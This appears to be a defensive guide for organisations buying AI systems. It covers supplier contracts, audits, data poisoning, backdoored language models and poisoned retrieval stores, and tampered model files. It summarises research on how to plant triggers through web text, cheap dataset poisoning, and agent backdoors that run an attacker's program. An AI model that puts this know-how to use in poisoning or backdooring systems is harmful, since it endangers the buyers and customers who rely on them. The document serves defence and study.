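| Bank assistant | Reduce the harm from prompt injection | Supplier | Results of attack tests, from the supplier | Independent tester hired by the bank |
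| Bank assistant | Protect the weights | Model's host | Audit report covering the model service, from the host through the supplier | Supplier, then bank |
| Bank assistant | Announce changes to the model | Host to supplier, supplier to bank | Model version in each log entry, from the supplier | Bank, against the approved version |

The last two rows are the weakest. The bank has no contract with the host, and a version name in a log shows only which model the host claims it ran. Rows like these need a second control that doesn't depend on the host, such as the code that limits which files the assistant can open. ETSI requires a system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and have other controls to reduce it.

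### What the published frameworks settle

None of the main public frameworks is enough by itself to fill in this table. ETSI's standard comes closest, because nearly every provision names a role. But it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and much of what a buyer needs is only recommended. The standard requires developers to test a system's security before release, but only recommends that they share the findings with the operator. It requires them to keep an audit trail of the design, but only recommends that they let operators see it. A supplier could therefore comply fully without showing the manufacturer any test results. Because a contract that only requires compliance with the standard leaves these recommendations optional, the buyer should list the ones it wants to make binding.

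The standard is also vague where several firms have the same role. The maker of a language model and the supplier that builds on it are both developers, so they formally have the same duties. Other provisions, including the one on analysing threats, name developers and operators together without dividing the work between them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts these firms in separate categories in its AI Controls Matrix. The bank's host would be a "model provider" and the bank's supplier an "application provider". Firms that run services in between have their own category. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent audit at least once a year and after significant changes. Auditors should review evidence such as model documentation, training datasets, logs and security settings, and the provider should then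 fix any problems on a set schedule.

The separation is less useful than it looks, at least for audits, because most of the audit advice for model providers repeats the advice for all providers. Under that advice, each provider audits what it is responsible for, but the text does not explain where one firm's responsibility ends and the next one's begins. It suggests sharing audit results with senior management, governance boards and compliance teams, which are normally inside the provider, so a bank that wants to read the report has to ask for it in the contract.

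The Australian Cyber Security Centre addresses developers and deployers together. It advises them to include "shared responsibility models" in their contracts but does not provide one. Its guidance is more useful for choosing what to ask a supplier than for deciding who should do which security work.

NIST's unfinished *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. That framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve rather than duties for particular firms. One outcome is that suppliers and customers have established and coordinated their cybersecurity roles, but the firms decide what those roles are. A buyer can therefore use the framework to look for gaps in its table, but not to decide who should fill them.

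The profile is still a preliminary draft. The comment period closed in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the comments as under review. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work, so buyers should not wait for NIST to settle those responsibilities.

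### Turning the table into contract terms

Each row of the table can become a promise to do something by a certain time and provide evidence that it was done. Draft Annex 11 and DORA are good models for the wording, even for buyers in other sectors. Clauses 7.2 to 7.5 of the draft annex cover audits, oversight, documents and contracts. Article 30 of DORA has one set of terms for all technology services and a stricter set for services that support a "critical or important" function. The bank has to decide which set applies. An assistant that only explains opening hours would probably not be critical, but one that becomes customers' main way to reach their accounts might be.

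| Term | Existing model | What to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Draft Annex 11: list the documents the supplier will provide | Sources of training data; results of attack tests, including failures |
| Audits | Draft Annex 11: agree the conditions. DORA, for critical functions: access for the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator | Training and labelling work, including at contractors |
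| Changes | DORA, for critical functions: notice of anything that could materially affect the service | Changes to the model, its settings, its standing instructions or the host's version |
| Incidents | Draft Annex 11: reporting and response times. DORA: help at no extra cost or at a price set in advance | Suspected poisoning or tampering, even if no data leaked |
| Buyer's data | DORA: protect the data and return it | No training on the data without separate consent |
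| Sub-suppliers | DORA: state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical function, and on what conditions | Name of the model's host; matching duties on evidence and notice |
| Inspections | Draft Annex 11: support on request. DORA: cooperation with the authorities | Access to someone who can explain the model |
| Exit | DORA: termination rights and, for critical functions, a transition period | Continued use of the last approved version where possible; deletion of the buyer's data |

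The supplier must be able to keep these promises, which is especially hard for notice of changes. Suppose the host gives the supplier 30 days' notice before it withdraws a version of the model, and the supplier needs 20 days to test its assistant on the new one. The bank then gets 10 days. If the bank needs 30 days for its own tests, a 30-day notice clause will not help unless the host agrees to give at least 50 days' notice or keeps the old version running longer. The bank should therefore ask to see the host's terms before it negotiates with the supplier.

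The contract should set separate terms for using the buyer's data to provide the service, keeping it to investigate faults and training on it. If the host trained its model on the bank's messages, the model might later reveal private details to strangers. Customers could also send messages designed to poison the next version. ETSI requires an outside developer to tell the operator how it will use people's data, including for retraining, but telling the operator doesn't prevent that use.

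The vial manufacturer may reasonably decide differently, because images of defective vials would help the supplier improve the model and contain no customer's secrets. The manufacturer could let the supplier use the images to retrain the model for the manufacturer's own production line, but forbid their use in models for competitors.

Clause 7.3 of the draft annex requires the manufacturer to oversee service providers through agreed service levels and performance indicators. *Draft Annex 11 Section 7* suggests targets for these, and useful starting points include a first response within four hours to incidents that affect drug production and 30 days' notice of non-critical changes. Its targets of 99.9% uptime and zero security events that affect production are less useful. Uptime does not measure tampering, because a tampered vial-inspection model can stay available while passing cracked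 vials. A target of zero events gives the supplier a reason not to report one. The manufacturer would do better to measure how quickly the supplier reports a problem after discovering it.

### How checks on suppliers fail

A questionnaire records what a supplier says about itself. A small firm could honestly answer "yes" to a question about protecting its training data because the folder has a password. The manufacturer would learn more by picking 20 training images and asking the supplier to show where each came from, who labelled it and who could have changed the label afterwards. If the supplier can't do this for 20 images, it probably can't do it for the rest.

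Certificates and audit reports are better evidence, but they often cover something other than the model. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a firm has a system for managing information security within a stated scope. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether certain controls worked over a period of months. Neither normally involves testing a model for backdoors. The scope may also include the supplier's offices and cloud accounts but leave out its training computers or labelling contractor. A SOC 2 report can exclude the controls of sub-suppliers, so a clean report on the bank's supplier might not cover the model's host. The buyer should read the scope, the dates and the exceptions before accepting either document.

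According to *Draft Annex 11 Section 7*, the biggest cloud companies generally don't grant traditional audit rights and offer certificates and compliance reports instead. The draft annex allows for this by accepting a thorough assessment in place of an audit. DORA is stricter about critical functions, although it lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the provider's other clients. Several banks can also commission a joint audit, which takes less of the provider's time and gives the banks more bargaining power than each would have alone.

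Even a supplier that welcomes auditors may depend on firms that the buyer has never heard of. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before their workshop, and 78% (about 14 people) reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The sample is small, and people who attend a workshop on supply-chain security may not be typical. Public records would not give most buyers the names of the firms their suppliers depend on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The documents omit private deals, and coverage is best around large model makers. Searching this map might help the bank learn about its host, but it would be less likely to reveal a small contractor that labels vial images.

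A security problem can travel far along such a chain, as an incident in March 2026 showed. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers released a corrupted version of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, which was available for 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that supplies data for AI, installed it and later reported a breach. Mercor's customers had not chosen LiteLLM, and an annual questionnaire would have been far too slow to warn them. If their contracts had required prompt notice of incidents at sub-suppliers, they could at least have known to check their data.

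The British defence think tank RUSI says that buyers may lack both the bargaining power and the technical visibility to check their suppliers' own suppliers, while suppliers can fairly reply that they are only one part of the supply chain. As a result, firms often trust suppliers without checking whether that trust is justified. A buyer with little bargaining power can still insist on a list of sub-suppliers, since a supplier's refusal to provide one is a reason to choose another supplier.

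### How secure the suppliers are

Black Kite (2026) conducted the largest recent survey of AI suppliers. The company has an interest in the result, because it sells security ratings of suppliers and its November report recommends continuous monitoring, which it offers. It scanned 18,160 AI suppliers from the outside and found signs of a critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of them, as Hinton reports. For 9.8%, the flaw was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

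These figures are probably higher than the number of firms an attacker could break into through such a flaw. Black Kite mostly compares the version number of a supplier's software with lists of known flaws, but a supplier can repair a flaw without changing the number. Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, calls a match "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

Black Kite directly tested for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets attackers knock a service offline. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies had appeared to be exposed. Black Kite confirmed exposure at 963, found the vulnerable feature switched off at 1,059 and could not determine whether the other 880 were exposed. Fewer than half of the companies it could check were exposed. Without Rapid Reset, the share of companies with a known exploited flaw drops from 9.8% to 5.5%. Other flaws may have a different rate of false alarms,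 so halving the 34.2% would not reliably correct it.

The figures on stolen passwords are more relevant to poisoning. In recent records from password-stealing malware, Black Kite found employee logins from 13.9% of data and labelling companies, compared with 4.1% of model and platform developers. An intruder might be able to use a stolen login at a labelling company to change labels before the images reach the supplier, although the login may no longer work. The difference between the two groups may also partly reflect company size, since larger firms have more computers to infect and Black Kite did not calculate a rate per employee.

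A buyer can use such a scan to choose questions for a supplier, but not to conclude that the supplier's model is secure. The scan examines internet-facing systems, so it cannot show whether someone mislabelled a training image or altered the weights. The survey also helps explain why elaborate audits often fail. Nearly half of the suppliers with a recorded headcount have ten or fewer employees, and a firm of that size may have nobody to complete a 300-question form. The buyer would get more useful answers by asking only for the few most important pieces of evidence.

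### What suppliers withhold, and possible compromises

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold details of their models. The weights and training methods may be their most valuable property, and an attacker could use the same details to design better attacks. The training data may include other customers' images, which the supplier has no right to show. Audits also take time, and a supplier with hundreds of customers can't host a week-long audit for each of them every year. Some suppliers, however, refuse because they never kept the records.

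ETSI's standard recommends that developers make security documents available to operators. It also recommends that developers check whether the model's outputs would let operators work out non-public details of the model or its training data. A supplier can cite the second recommendation when a buyer relies on the first.

Most buyers can do without the weights if they can get evidence about them. These compromises protect the supplier while giving the buyer something to check:

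- The supplier lets the buyer's staff read sensitive documents on its premises or screens, without taking copies.
- An independent tester examines the model and the training records, then reports the findings without the secrets.
- The supplier describes the training data by source, date and type of licence, and lets the buyer trace a small sample.
- The host offers fixed versions and early access to new ones, as ETSI recommends, so that the buyer can test a change before it takes effect.
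- An escrow agent holds the model files and releases them if the supplier closes.

An independent tester is usually the best choice for the vial inspector, whose training data is the largest unknown. The buyer should help choose the tester and agree the scope, because a supplier that controls both can steer the testing away from its product's weak points. For the bank, fixed model versions matter more, because even a perfect report on last month's model is of little use if the host has since replaced it. The buyer can also keep its tests secret. A supplier that has never seen the bank's test messages cannot tune the assistant to pass them.

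If a supplier refuses every compromise, the buyer can limit the product to work where a failure would do little harm, or buy a different product. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of participants, or about five people, said their organisation had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. Changing vendors is much easier before the vial line or the bank's call centre depends on the product, so the buyer should agree the terms for evidence and exit before it signs.

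## Keeping poisoned data out of the model

The contract can give the buyer a right to evidence about training data, but someone still has to keep the data clean. The vial supplier can do this fairly well, because it has a limited number of images and can find out who labelled each one. The maker of the bank's language model has a much harder job, because it trains on more web text than anyone could read. The bank can do little about that text, but it can control the documents its assistant looks up and limit what the assistant can do if the model has a backdoor.

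### Four ways to poison a system

The simplest method is to change labels, for example by marking real pictures of cracked vials as "good". This probably works best if the false labels all concern one kind of defect, such as cracks near the base. If the attacker picks cracks at random, the training data will also contain many similar cracks with correct labels, and the model may learn little from the false ones.

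To create a backdoor, the attacker plants examples that share a trigger, such as pictures of cracked vials with a small blue dot in one corner, all labelled "good". Legitimate pictures don't have the dot, so nothing else in the data contradicts the link between the dot and that label.

Language models learn from public web pages, so an attacker can plant text there. The text may contain a trigger or just repeat a false claim. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes two cheap ways to do this. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and replace its content. About $1,000 is often enough for an effective attack, and $60 could be enough for one large image dataset. Wikipedia publishes copies of its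 pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, when volunteers may not have time to correct it. This method could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

The last method puts false documents in the store that the system searches for answers, without changing the model. A false document takes effect as soon as the system finds it and normally stops having an effect when someone deletes it. Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't need an instruction, so a page that gives the wrong fee for closing an account is enough.

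### Where poison enters and who controls the entry point

| Entry point | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Pages used to train the bank's language model | Website owners, then the model's maker |
| Outside datasets and models | A public image model that the vial supplier adapts | Their makers; the supplier chooses which to use |
| Labels | "Good" or "defective" on each vial image | Supplier or its labelling contractor |
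| Buyer's records | Images from the vial line; a hospital's scans | Buyer, until it sends them to the supplier |
| Feedback | Inspectors' corrections; customers' ratings of answers | Buyer controls its staff's accounts; supplier decides what to train on |
| Looked-up documents | The bank's price lists; customers' files | Bank |

Three of these six entry points are partly or wholly the buyer's responsibility, though buyers tend to think of poisoning as the supplier's problem. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the law firm Penningtons, lists internal company records and employee feedback among the ways poisoned data can get in, alongside bought datasets and web text.

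*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospital employees with access, including radiology technicians, laboratory staff and data analysts, could poison a model through their normal work, without breaking into anything. In one scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a hospital archive that later supplies a million training images. The paper estimates that a hospital would need 6 to 12 months to notice. The scenarios are hypothetical and the detection times are expert guesses, but the point about access is sound, because a hospital can't run its archive without letting staff add to it.

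Records are riskier when their labels come from the model's own decisions. Suppose the manufacturer labels a vial "good" whenever the model passes it, and sends the pictures back for retraining. If the model misses some cracks, the retrained model would learn to miss them too. The manufacturer should send only labels that a person has confirmed, or clearly mark which ones came from the model.

### How much poison it takes

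Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a great deal of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models need more poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

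The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples in that stage from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

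Gibberish is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as giving out a fraudster's account number. They put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not have to get them past any filters. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that models get before release. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

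A study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 looked at false medical claims instead of triggers. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reports that its researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, and common medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. A separate program that compared the models' answers with a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because the attack needs no trigger, any patient who asks about the topic could get a bad answer. But the researchers only simulated the attack, so the study does not show that a real attacker could get the same text into a commercial model's training data.

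#### Surviving later training

The strongest evidence on whether planted behaviour survives later training comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that types commands into a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website.

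The backdoor survived, and the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests with the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. On a standard set of requests without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability. Requiring only one success in 32 tries favors the attacker, but an agent that works all day might well meet the trigger that often.

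The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the planted documents. When they imitated conversations in which an assistant runs the command, the success rate with the largest model was only 3.2%. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary-looking prose, such as technical notes, that stated as fact that the path calls for the command. Such prose is also harder to filter out because it has no unusual format.

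This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. The lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, 1 part in 200,000, took 2,500 documents, so the main experiment must have used about 500,000. In a single training run at the lowest rate, with a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests. They did not test the file-path trigger at lower rates.

#### Getting the text into the training data

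Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real websites, they planted poisoned comments in stored copies of the pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters of one openly published dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages.

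At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Skipping pages without comments would cut that to about 6,300 attempts, which is easy for a program that posts automatically. Matching Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents would take more than 12 million comments, which are much harder to post unnoticed.

Even the lower number is uncertain. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents. Some websites also block automated posts in ways that stored pages don't show, and the big AI companies may filter data differently.

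Graf and colleagues also trained models on such comments, which favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the output of their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model's did. Further training on clean conversations cut the difference to 2.6 points. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas the backdoor Hu and colleagues studied got stronger with model size. This may be because clean conversations weaken a mild preference but almost never contain the trigger, so they do nothing to correct a backdoor. Neither team tested this explanation, and all their models were tiny by commercial standards. A bank should not assume that a larger model is safer.

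Abtahi and colleagues summarise earlier laboratory experiments on image models, the kind of model the vial inspector uses. In datasets of 10,000 to a million images, 100 to 500 poisoned images created backdoors that worked 70% to 95% of the time. Most of the experiments used standard photo collections. The results suggest that a few hundred images could be enough to poison the vial model, but they don't show how many false labels without a trigger would be needed to poison it.

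There is less evidence of real attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says in a case study that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but the case study names no victim.

### False documents in a store

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a store for passages related to the user's question and gives the language model both the question and the passages. A false document therefore works only if the search finds it and its text leads the model to the attacker's answer.

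*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that both were easy in a simple system. Its attack added five false texts for each target question to a store of nearly 2.7 million texts, and the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Such attacks often copy the expected question into the false text so that the search ranks it highly.

Real systems usually split documents into short passages before storing them, which can separate the copied question from the false answer. According to *Confundo* (2026), this makes earlier attacks much less effective than their published success rates suggest, but the paper also presents an attack designed to work despite the splitting. Many systems also have a reranker, a second model that examines the search results more carefully and reorders them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that this sharply reduced the success of earlier attacks but didn't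 stop stronger ones.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026), an independent researcher, tried 50 attacks on a store of 67,941 posts from a security forum. When the system searched only by similarity of meaning, it retrieved the planted documents in 38% of the attacks. Adding an ordinary keyword search reduced that to zero. When the attacker designed the documents to do well in both kinds of search, between 20% and 44% of attacks succeeded. The bank should ask its supplier to use a combined search, since it costs little, but should not treat it as a complete defence.

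Medical stores have an extra weakness, because diagnosis is often uncertain and a false entry can look like a reasonable opinion. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added 40 entries, under 1% of the store, to collections of medical images and reports. To avoid obvious errors, they made small changes, such as calling an "acute" finding "chronic". On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 78%. It scored 67% without the store, so switching the store off would have lowered accuracy more than the attack did. On another set of X-rays, accuracy fell by only about one point. Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add entries, which is something the hospital controls.

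A supplier may offer to filter suspicious documents out of the search results. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without such defences. Some defences blocked attacks but also produced the attacker's wrong answer where it had not appeared without the defence. A supplier that reports only how many attacks it blocked could therefore be hiding wrong answers that its defence caused. The bank should also ask how many correct answers the defence spoils when the store is clean.

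The bank's best protection is to control who can add documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a planted document can keep affecting queries while it is in the store. Customers have to be able to send letters and forms, but these should go only into their own files, so that a false document can mislead the assistant only about that customer. Price lists and policies affect everyone, so the bank should keep them in a separate store, remove old versions and have a named employee approve each document. The bank gives the supplier the list of approved documents, and the supplier records which documents the assistant used for each answer so that the bank can trace a wrong answer to its source.

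### Recording where the data came from

Protecting training data starts with a record of where each item came from. For every image, the vial supplier should record the plant, camera and date, who labelled it and who has changed it since. NSA recommends a ledger that people can add to but not edit, with a cryptographic signature on the original data and on each revision by the person who made it. Nobody can then change an image or label without leaving a trace, unless they have someone else's signing key.

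The manufacturer keeps the same kind of record for the images it contributes and sends that record with the images. The manufacturer should be able to pick any image in the supplier's list and get its history. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping outside data on an isolated system until someone has tested it. The supplier should do this with the manufacturer's images too, since intruders can get into a long-standing customer's systems too.

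The bank can't get a record like this for its language model. NSA suggests asking the model's maker to certify that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. This certificate is worth requesting because the maker has to check the data to provide it, but it does not cover poison that nobody has found. NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor". It adds that makers should ideally describe their filters and provide test results. The bank would learn more from these than from the certificate.

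### Controlling label changes

Suppose the supplier has 50,000 images for retraining the vial model: 47,800 of good vials and 2,200 of defective ones, including 1,000 with cracks. The manufacturer's inspectors correct labels in the supplier's labelling tool. An attacker steals one inspector's password and relabels 200 images of cracked vials from "defective" to "good". The tool accepts every change because the account has permission to change labels.

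The supplier checks 500 images at random. Since 0.4% of the labels in the set are false, the sample will contain two false labels on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 13% (0.996^500). Finding two may not help much, because people make honest mistakes and two wrong labels in 500 would not look like an attack. For a 99% chance of finding at least one, the supplier would have to check about 1,140 images, and most of the false labels would still be in the set.

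Now suppose the tool logs every change, and the log lists 600 changes since the last approved version, of which 400 were honest corrections and 200 were false labels. A second inspector who looks at all 600 images will find every false label, assuming the cracks are visible. This takes only slightly more work than the random check. The log would also make it obvious that one account had made 200 changes in the same direction.

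The review depends on a complete log, and an intruder with greater access might delete entries. The supplier should therefore also compare the current labels with a saved copy of the last approved set, which reveals every difference, logged or not. Neither method finds images that were falsely labelled from the start, so new images need a second opinion, at least those labelled "good" after the line rejected the vial.

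Some restrictions would have stopped the attack earlier. The supplier can require a second person to approve any change from "defective" to "good", since such a change can let bad vials out. It can also limit how many labels one account may change in a day and require more than a password to log in. The manufacturer has to close the accounts of inspectors who leave and tell the supplier at once if someone steals a password. Before each retraining, the supplier sends the manufacturer the list of changed labels and the result of the second review.

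### Fixing the dataset version

Once the reviewers have finished, the supplier should make sure nobody changes the data before training. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the files. Changing a single label gives a completely different code. Before training starts, the training program calculates the hash again, and it stops if the two hashes don't match. For a signed database, NSA similarly advises aborting the training and auditing the database for changes if the check fails.

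The manufacturer can use hashes in the same way for the images it sends. It calculates a hash for each batch and sends the hashes to the supplier through a separate channel, so that an intruder who alters the images on the way can't also replace the hashes. For public datasets that are lists of web addresses, comparing each downloaded file with a hash of the original shows whether the content has changed, as it would if someone had bought an expired address and replaced the file.

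A hash proves only that the data have not changed since someone calculated it. As the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, it does not cover changes made before publication. If the supplier had calculated the hash after the attacker changed the 200 labels, the poisoned set would have passed every later hash check. The supplier therefore has to review the data before calculating the hash. It then gives the manufacturer the hash, the date of the review and the version of the model trained on that set.

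### Filtering

NSA recommends using software to check for unusual data before every training run, including small updates. For the vial images, the supplier can use the last approved model as a filter, running it on every image labelled "good" and having a person look at the ones the model rejects.

After the attack, 48,000 images have that label. If the model performs as it does on the line, it will reject about 239 of the 47,800 good vials and 196 of the 200 cracked ones. A person checking those roughly 435 rejected images would find nearly all the false labels, even without a log. Training sets often contain more difficult images than the line produces, so the real numbers would probably be worse. The method also fails if the old model already has the same blind spot. The supplier should report how many images it removed or relabelled, and why, because a sudden rise may be the first sign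 of an attack.

Filters work less well on text. The dataset filters that Graf and colleagues tested evaluate whole pages, and they let through planted comments (5.5%) nearly as often as natural ones (7.2%). A better filter could treat comments separately from the main text or leave them out, but only the model's maker can make that change.

NSA also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison if there are few poisoned examples. It published this advice in May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues showed that adding clean data hardly affected their backdoors. Buyers should not accept a dataset's size as evidence that it is safe. More clean images might still help against the 200 false labels, because correctly labelled cracks directly contradict them, whereas clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

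### Separating duties

These controls fail if one person can bypass all of them. At the supplier, the person who labels images should not approve label changes, and neither the labeler nor the approver should be able to edit the log or start a training run. A third person should calculate the hash and keep the saved copies. The stolen account in the example could then have proposed 200 false labels but not put them into the model.

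Drug companies already work this way, with a quality unit that is independent of production. A supplier with ten employees may not have enough people to do the same, in which case the manufacturer can take over one of the roles. The review of changed labels is the most sensible choice, because the manufacturer's inspectors know what a cracked vial looks like. The supplier should give the manufacturer a list of who holds each role and which accounts they use, so that the manufacturer can compare it with the names in the log.

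### Testing after each training run

NSA advises retesting a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it. The supplier runs the test on images that none of the labellers can access. A common shortcut is to set aside part of the training images for testing. If the supplier did this after the attack, some of the 200 false labels would end up in the test, and a model that passed those cracked vials would be marked correct.

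The supplier should calculate the detection rate for each kind of defect as well as the overall rate. Suppose the test has 1,000 defective vials, of which 100 are cracked, and the old model caught 98% of all the defective vials and 98% of the cracked ones. If the new model misses another 20 cracked vials, its overall rate falls only to 96%, which might still be acceptable, but its rate for cracks falls to an unacceptable 78%. The supplier should send the manufacturer the overall and individual rates for both the new and previous versions. The manufacturer should also keep some test images that the supplier has never seen.

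Such a test can reveal false labels that affect ordinary vials, but it will usually miss a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger. The *Nature Medicine* study and Hu and colleagues both found the same problem with benchmarks for language models. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, and that checking an agent's actions before they take effect is the more practical defence. The bank can therefore require a person to approve risky actions, in addition to the limits it sets in ordinary code.

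## Checking that the model has not been altered

Even if the training data is clean, an intruder could replace the finished vial model's weights at the supplier, on the way to the plant or on the inspection server. If the supplier signs the model's files, the manufacturer can detect most of these changes by checking the signature. The check misses changes made before the files were signed or in the server's memory after the model was loaded. The bank never receives its language model's files, so it depends on the host for evidence that the model has not been altered.

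### Where someone can change a finished model

The basic check compares the installed files with a list that the supplier signed at release. It works for only some of the routes an attacker could take:

| Place | Example | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's build system (the computers that train and package the model) | An intruder swaps the weights before release | No, if it happens before signing |
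| Public model library | Someone uploads a hostile file under a name like that of a well-known model | Only if the original maker signed its files |
| Delivery | An intruder replaces the files on a download server | Yes |
| Storage at the plant | An administrator copies other weights over the approved ones | Yes |
| Settings | Someone changes the score at which the system rejects a vial | Only if a signed list covers the settings |
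| Memory | A hostile program rewrites the weights after the server has loaded them | No |
| Firmware (the built-in software of a server's chips) | An intruder takes over a chip that can write to the server's memory | No |

The build system is the most valuable target, because a change made there can be sent to every customer under a valid signature. Both people and programs have accounts on it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) estimates that companies have more than 80 non-human accounts for every human one. A supplier that makes its engineers log in with more than a password should also check which automated accounts can write to the release folder.

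Settings are easy to overlook. Suppose the vial system rejects any vial with a defect score of 0.50 or more. If someone raises that limit to 0.95, many cracked vials will pass even though the weights have not changed.

If the vial supplier starts from a public image model, it depends on the security of the public library that hosts the model. An attacker can upload a malicious model to the library or break into the library itself, as happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, the largest one.

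### Model files that run code

Altered weights can make a model give wrong answers. A model file can also contain a malicious program that runs when someone loads the file and can steal passwords or install malware, even though the model may still inspect vials correctly.

Some file formats allow a model file to run malicious code. Many developers who use PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, save their models in one such format, Python's pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. An instruction can call almost any function on the computer, including one that downloads and starts another program. The computer follows the instructions while loading the file, so the attack works even if nobody uses the model.

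Safetensors, a newer format, stores a short description of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. The loading program only reads this data and runs no code from the file. Some other formats, such as TensorFlow's SavedModel, also store the model's calculations, and an attacker can include among them an operation that reads or writes files.

Some models stored in a safe format such as Safetensors come with separate Python code, which the loading software will run if the developer allows it. The format also does not reveal altered weights, because they differ from the originals only in their numerical values.

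Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, less than 1% of the more than two million models there. Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in public code, at 21,313 places in 5,040 projects. Developers had adapted flagged models into 419 new ones, and 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face referred to flagged models. Projects that mentioned flagged models had produced 185 software packages.

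A flag is a warning rather than proof of an attack. The flagged models include YOLO11, a popular image model published under its maker's name. The flagged model that appears most often in code is a dummy model for testing software.

How developers load these models is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues examined non-test code in 817 projects, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a hash or signature check. They also found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for that model's particular weakness. In 553 of them, the code lacked a suitable safeguard or had turned it off. Some of these projects may be safer than they look, because PyTorch has blocked most of the instructions a pickle file can contain by default since January 2025. The vial supplier's private code may also be better than average public code, but its engineers probably use the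 same libraries.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind, in which attackers put cryptocurrency-mining malware into the YOLO software files that download and load models. Clean weights would not have protected a supplier that installed the compromised software, so a supplier's signed list has to cover code as well as weights.

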